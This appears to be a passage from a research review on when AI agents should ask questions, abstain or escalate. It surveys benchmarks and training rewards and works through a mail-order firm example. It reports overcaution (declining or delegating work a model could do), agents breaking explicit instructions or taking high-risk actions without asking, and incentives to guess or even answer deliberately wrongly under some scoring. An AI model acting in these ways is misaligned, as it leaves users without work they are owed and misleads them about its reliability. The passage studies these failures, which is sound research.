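A rate of 3% is too low only if more questions would have prevented errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier version of the SWE-chat data, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of the episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those involved an underspecified request. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. Together, the two shares imply that a question would have been the obvious remedy in about 12% of all episodes.

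The agent broke an explicit instruction far more often (38%), and sometimes that instruction was not to ask for confirmation. In another 11%, it acted before looking at enough of the project, so it needed to read more rather than ask. These shares exclude mistakes that developers fixed without comment, but they suggest that asking more questions would by itself prevent only a minority of the problems.

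The strongest recent models ask more questions, though not always about missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an October study of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, included tasks in which users requested information but left out some of their requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all models asked across the benchmark, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

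### What questions cost

Unnecessary questions tire people, but counting questions is a poor way to measure how much. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring in 75% of the cases where they had a preference. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time.

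Even good questions can make people less likely to notice a model's errors. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read model responses, some of which contained errors. When the model had asked clarifying questions first, people agreed with the faulty passage 66% of the time, compared with 57% otherwise. They later reported having noticed the error in 40% of cases, compared with 50% when the model had asked nothing. Perhaps people assume that a model that has asked about their needs has also met them. If so, someone at the firm who has just explained what "urgent" means may check the labels less carefully.

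The benefit of asking also depends on the setting and on who answers. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents flawed requests and simulated users with different temperaments, including a dependent one who tends to ask the agent what would work best. Agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases instead of asking. Clarification helped agents when they could inspect the system they were working on, such as a database, but made them perform worse with outside services they couldn't inspect. Bao and colleagues attribute this decline to the extra text the agents had to handle.

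In Wu, Huang and colleagues' *HAS-BENCH* (2026), agents working with a simulated person as an equal partner completed up to 65% of the tasks they had failed alone. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest economy flights, but an agent working alone never asked about the cabin and rebooked the passenger in business class. With an equal partner, the agent asked and got the booking right. When the person took the lead, the booking was also right but took 50% more turns. Across the benchmark, increasing human involvement beyond an equal partnership brought smaller gains and sometimes losses.

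A person's attention becomes scarcer when several tasks need it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses this case and notes that an agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks, but spends time it could have used for independent work. An agent that does ask can keep working while it waits for an answer. At the mail-order firm, it could print labels for the orders marked urgent in both columns and hold back only those on which the columns conflict.

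## Prompting and training models to abstain or escalate

An agent that can ask a good question may still guess, because its training rewarded guessing. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never does worse on average than abstaining.

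Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep inventing facts, despite efforts to stop them, because benchmarks count every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under this scoring, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

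They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*). On average, an answer is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above 0 only if *p* > *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and an answer is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) This is the earlier rule for when to attempt a task, with a gain of 1 for success. The mail-order firm's loss of 4 corresponds to *t* = 0.8.

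A penalty gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to know *p*.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why there are so many facts that models can only guess. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to abstain on these, but scoring answers only as right or wrong discourages abstaining.

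### What reasoning training does to abstention

If the scoring argument is right, training that rewards only right answers should make models abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often models abstained when they should have, using 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog, stating the dose in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

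Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had built them. They abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects of their reasoning training. However, both had learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with a reward.

Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose during training on example conversations and people's preferences, then fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

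Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one model, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it got more answers right, but it abstained no more often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems internally but don't report this in their answers.

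These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's leading models guess at rates from 4% to 59% on the Artificial Analysis benchmark, so frequent guessing isn't an unavoidable result of making models stronger.

### What a prompt can change

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that describes the situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were inappropriate. They doubt that the prompt improves models' grasp of uncertainty.

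Earlier results support that doubt. Telling agents to check tool results hardly helped them detect faults, and showing models their own failures mostly made them more cautious without making them better at telling which tasks they would fail.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) directly asked models to decide, before solving each of 490 maths problems, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Every model they tested, including members of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more problems than it got right. They used only one prompt, so a different one might have worked better.

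### Teaching "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to ask it questions with known answers, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it to imitate the result through supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can teach models to say that they don't know. But the examples reflect what the model knew before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change what it knows.

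Reinforcement learning instead rewards replies that the model writes itself. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) shows why the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, can't teach abstention. An invented answer and an honest "I don't know" get the same score, so when a group contains only these two kinds of reply, none scores above the average and training doesn't make abstaining more likely.

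*TruthRL* scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and compares each reply's score with its group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is −0.5, so training favours the abstention. If it contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25, so training discourages the abstention. Abstention became rarer during training in groups with at least one right answer, which is some protection against a model that learns to decline everything.

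Under this reward, an abstention scores above average only when the wrong answers in its group outnumber the right ones. The reward therefore trains the model to answer when its chance of being right is above one half, whatever the stakes in use. The firm's threshold is 0.8, and training the model to meet it would require a score of −4 for wrong answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A firm could choose its own threshold if the model gave it a reliable probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give one with a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, answers and then states its confidence *q*. It earns 1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

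*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. The score is then *p*², so choosing the answer most likely to be correct also raises it. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected score is 0.36 if the stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if it is 100%.

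Some ways of scoring a model's stated confidence can reward it for deliberately answering wrongly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and inaccurate confidence incurs a logarithmic penalty. A model that is right half the time and states a confidence of 50% then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 instead by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two passages. They had removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They tested it on six sets of questions not used in training, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and two kinds of maths. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

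| | Training task: AUROC | Training task: calibration error | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward made calibration on new tasks worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the pre-training calibration error. RLCR was almost as accurate as the right-or-wrong reward on the training task (62.1% against 63.0%) and slightly more accurate on new tasks (56.2% against 53.9%).

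The model ranked its answers almost as well on the new tasks as on the training task, but its calibration error was seven times as large. The same thing happened with P(IK) in 2022. The firm therefore still couldn't take a stated 80% at face value on customs questions.

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before training it on maths with RLCR. It became the best calibrated of their models on new subjects, but its accuracy there dropped significantly, possibly because the imitation made it forget other skills.

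### Choosing between solving and delegating

When a model only states its confidence, someone else must still decide whether it should abstain or escalate. Yang and colleagues trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to make that decision before attempting a task.

Each model first attempted every training question five times. A maths question was labelled "solve" if the model answered it correctly at least once. Science questions needed three correct answers because they were multiple-choice and easier to guess. All other questions were labelled "delegate". The models then learned to predict the label from the question alone. Under supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to produce either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. Under reinforcement learning, it wrote its own analysis and decision, and received a reward of 1 if the decision matched the label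 and −1 if it didn't.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3 models chose "solve" almost every time, so all 16 tries at a question usually earned the same reward. Yang and colleagues therefore began the training with questions on which the 16 decisions differed. Without this step, Qwen3-8B ended up choosing to solve 484 of the 490 maths problems.

They scored decisions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions. On maths, Qwen3-4B would have scored 0.43 by always choosing "solve" and about 0.47 by deciding at random. They judged each model's decisions against what it could solve after the training, not before.

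| Macro F1 | Maths: best supervised | Maths: reinforcement | Science: best supervised | Science: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Reinforcement learning had a clear lead in the small models, but the lead nearly vanished in the larger ones, and in science it reversed. This is a reason for caution in extending the result to much larger models.

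The more consistent advantage of reinforcement learning was that the models could still solve problems afterwards. After training to copy bare labels, the six models kept on average only 34% of their original accuracy in maths and 20% in science. They may have learned to reply with a label even when asked for a solution. Copying explanations preserved 83% to 91% of accuracy, and reinforcement learning preserved about 100%.

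In a further comparison on the two smallest models, Yang and colleagues tried gentler forms of supervised training, such as training a small add-on or mixing in ordinary problems. Several preserved nearly all the models' accuracy, but reinforcement learning still gave the best decisions in all four tests, by 0.10 or more in maths. In science, it led by only 0.67 to 0.65 on Qwen3-4B, although the supervised version had lost 11% of its problem-solving accuracy.

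One reason for the difference is that imitation taught a model how often to delegate better than which problems to delegate. After learning to imitate a larger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen "solve". With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

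Such decisions can be useful even when they are imperfect. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the maths problems correctly, and a much larger model answered 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose 73 problems to delegate to the larger model, the pair answered 80% correctly, compared with 72% when the same number were chosen at random. Delegating 15% of the problems gave about two-thirds of the gain from using the larger model for every problem.

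Checking whether five separate answers agree is a strong alternative to training when failed attempts do no harm. It gave Qwen3-4B a macro F1 of 0.75 in science, well above the 0.64 from reinforcement learning, but the model has to do the work five times before it decides.

### Rewards for questions, and tasks with no way through

An agent often needs to find a gap in its information and ask about it, which is a different skill from predicting failure. Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench to train Qwen3 32B to do this. The model earned a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

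These numbers determine how readily the model learns to ask. Without the final reward, a question with probability *p* of finding a gap has an expected reward of 0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, finding one also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the break-even probability to about 15%. Trinh and colleagues wanted the model to explore, but a firm whose staff have little time would need a larger penalty.

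Researchers trained one version of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 held-out tasks from both areas. Both versions found more gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions. They also solved more tasks, although training didn't reward solving them. The gains were smaller in the area each version hadn't been trained on.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. It may instead have learned a habit of asking specific questions. Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so this habit would help in both areas. A test with complete instructions, where every question is unnecessary, would distinguish the two explanations.

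Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask and no working tool, and it has to stop. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in training. Its simulated tools time out, reject requests or return wrong data. In some tasks, the agent can succeed by trying again. In others, it has to switch to a different tool. In the rest, no approach works, and the agent should escalate.

The reward gives no credit for escalating correctly, because Chen and colleagues feared that agents would learn to give up too early. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a third of the tasks are impossible, the agent can complete 25% of the others, and it earns 1 for either completing a task or stopping on an impossible one. If it can't tell the two kinds of task apart, always stopping earns 0.33 on average and always trying earns 0.17, so training would produce an agent that never tries.

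Chen and colleagues' agent had to learn when to stop from written instructions, penalties for repeating the same call, and exposure to blocked tasks. The final tests measured completed tasks, so they don't show whether the agent stops at the right time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether it learned to abstain.

Training made Qwen3-4B better at working around faulty tools, raising its success rate on 402 held-out customer-service tasks with such tools from 20.1% to 26.4%. Adding notes to the untrained model's prompt worked better, raising the rate to 36.9%. The notes listed substitute tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and how often agents had recovered from each fault. Training and notes together raised the rate to 40.8%.

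### Whether the training carries over to new kinds of failure

The firm can't list every context shift in advance, so it needs an agent that can learn from some unfamiliar situations to recognise others. The table shows how far each study tested this ability. Where the table gives a range, it covers different models or training subjects.

| Study | Training | New test | Result on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
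| Damani and colleagues | Questions with missing passages | Six other sets of questions | AUROC 0.68, against 0.54 before training |
| Yang and colleagues | Science | Maths | Macro F1 0.78–0.79 |
| Yang and colleagues | Maths | Science | Macro F1 0.51–0.63 |
| Yang and colleagues | Maths or science | Python programming | Macro F1 0.57–0.64, against 0.36–0.41 before training |
| Trinh and colleagues | Database or coding tasks | The other kind of task | Better questions, but smaller gains |
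| Chen and colleagues | Retail customer service | Airline service, function calling, telecoms | 2.7 points, 1.5 points, no clear gain |

In each of the last three tests in the table, the subject matter is different but the reason for failure is the same. The programming problems, like the maths and science questions, are complete and have checkable answers, and the model fails because they are too hard. The database and coding tasks have the same three kinds of gap and the same simulated person. The airline and telecoms tasks have the same nine tool faults as the retail tasks. The 1.5-point gain on function calling amounts to three tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance.

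The strongest transfer result, from science to maths, may also have been easier to achieve than it seems. The maths test mixes school exercises with competition problems, so a model can do well by recognising which type a problem is. Yang and colleagues checked this for models trained on maths by shuffling their decisions within each collection of problems. Qwen3-4B still scored 0.70 after the shuffle, compared with 0.80 for its real decisions, so most of its advantage over random decisions came from distinguishing the collections. When transferring from maths to science, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51, about the same as random decisions.

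The programming result is better evidence. Yang and colleagues compared the models' decisions with the models' own success rates and with those of OLMoE, a small model from another developer. A model's decisions correlated with its own success at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success, and with OLMoE's success at 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for its own. The decisions therefore reflected more than which problems are hard for models in general, at least as far as OLMoE's results measure that.

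Damani and colleagues came closest to testing a model on questions it might fail for a different reason than in training. Their training questions were uncertain because passages were missing, whereas the new tests included obscure facts and long calculations. The model could still rank its answers, which suggests that it learned something broader than how to spot a missing passage. But a person had written each question to have one fixed answer, and the answers didn't depend on the current date or a working tool.

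There is also evidence that training a model to abstain for some reasons doesn't help it abstain for others. The early stages of Tülu 3's training raised abstention on most kinds of question in AbstentionBench but lowered it on questions that left out necessary details, like the one about the dog. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. Across the models they tested, those that answered more questions correctly also tended to abstain less on questions about drifted facts, the firm's worry, where the answer had changed since the model's training cutoff.

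A direct test of transfer would train a model to abstain or escalate on hard subjects and missing details, then test it on facts that have changed since training and tools that fail without an error message. It would also include ordinary tasks to check for needless caution. None of these studies ran such a test. Even if the training transferred perfectly, the model couldn't detect a change that left no trace in its weights or input, though it could still learn to look up facts such as the postal rate every time.

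### Too much caution, too little, and out-of-date self-assessment

Abstention training can make a model useless if the model learns to decline work it could do. When Qwen3-4B was trained on science and tested on programming, it more often made the opposite mistake, attempting problems it failed to solve. It delegated 81 of 722 problems, about 15 of which it would have solved, and failed about 168 of the 641 it attempted. It therefore delegated only 28% of the problems it couldn't solve, though it lost few successes by delegating.

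Under the firm's payoffs of 1 for a success and −4 for a failure, the untrained model averages about −0.62 per problem when it attempts everything. The trained model averages about −0.28, which is better but still worse than declining everything.

The labels partly determine how cautious a model becomes. Suppose it has a 20% chance of solving a maths problem on each try. The chance of at least one right answer in five tries is

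1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

so the problem will usually get the label "solve", although the model will fail four times out of five when it has only one try. A firm with a threshold of 0.8 would need labels that demand success nearly every time.

Labels can also go out of date during training. Yang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B as it learned to reproduce bare labels for science questions. Its decisions increasingly matched the original labels, but its ability to answer the questions collapsed after the first pass through the data. It kept choosing "solve" for questions it could once answer. Comparing its decisions only with the original labels would have missed this collapse.

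This didn't happen with reinforcement learning. Across eight tests in maths and coding, 4.5% of the labels changed after training, fewer than the 5.4% expected from the randomness of repeated attempts. But these tests measured only changes caused by the self-assessment training. Later training, a new tool or a replacement model can also change what an agent can do. When Yang and colleagues used a model trained from Qwen3-8B to decide which problems the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B should attempt, the share it chose was 11 percentage points higher than the share the smaller model could solve.

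Yang and colleagues also selected medical questions for further training based on a model's tendency to delegate, which raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on such questions from 42% to about 56%. A model that improves like this may then make the opposite error and continue to delegate questions it has since learned to answer. After every update, the firm could have its agent choose which past upgrades to attempt, then run all of them several times on a copy of the files and compare the choices with the results.
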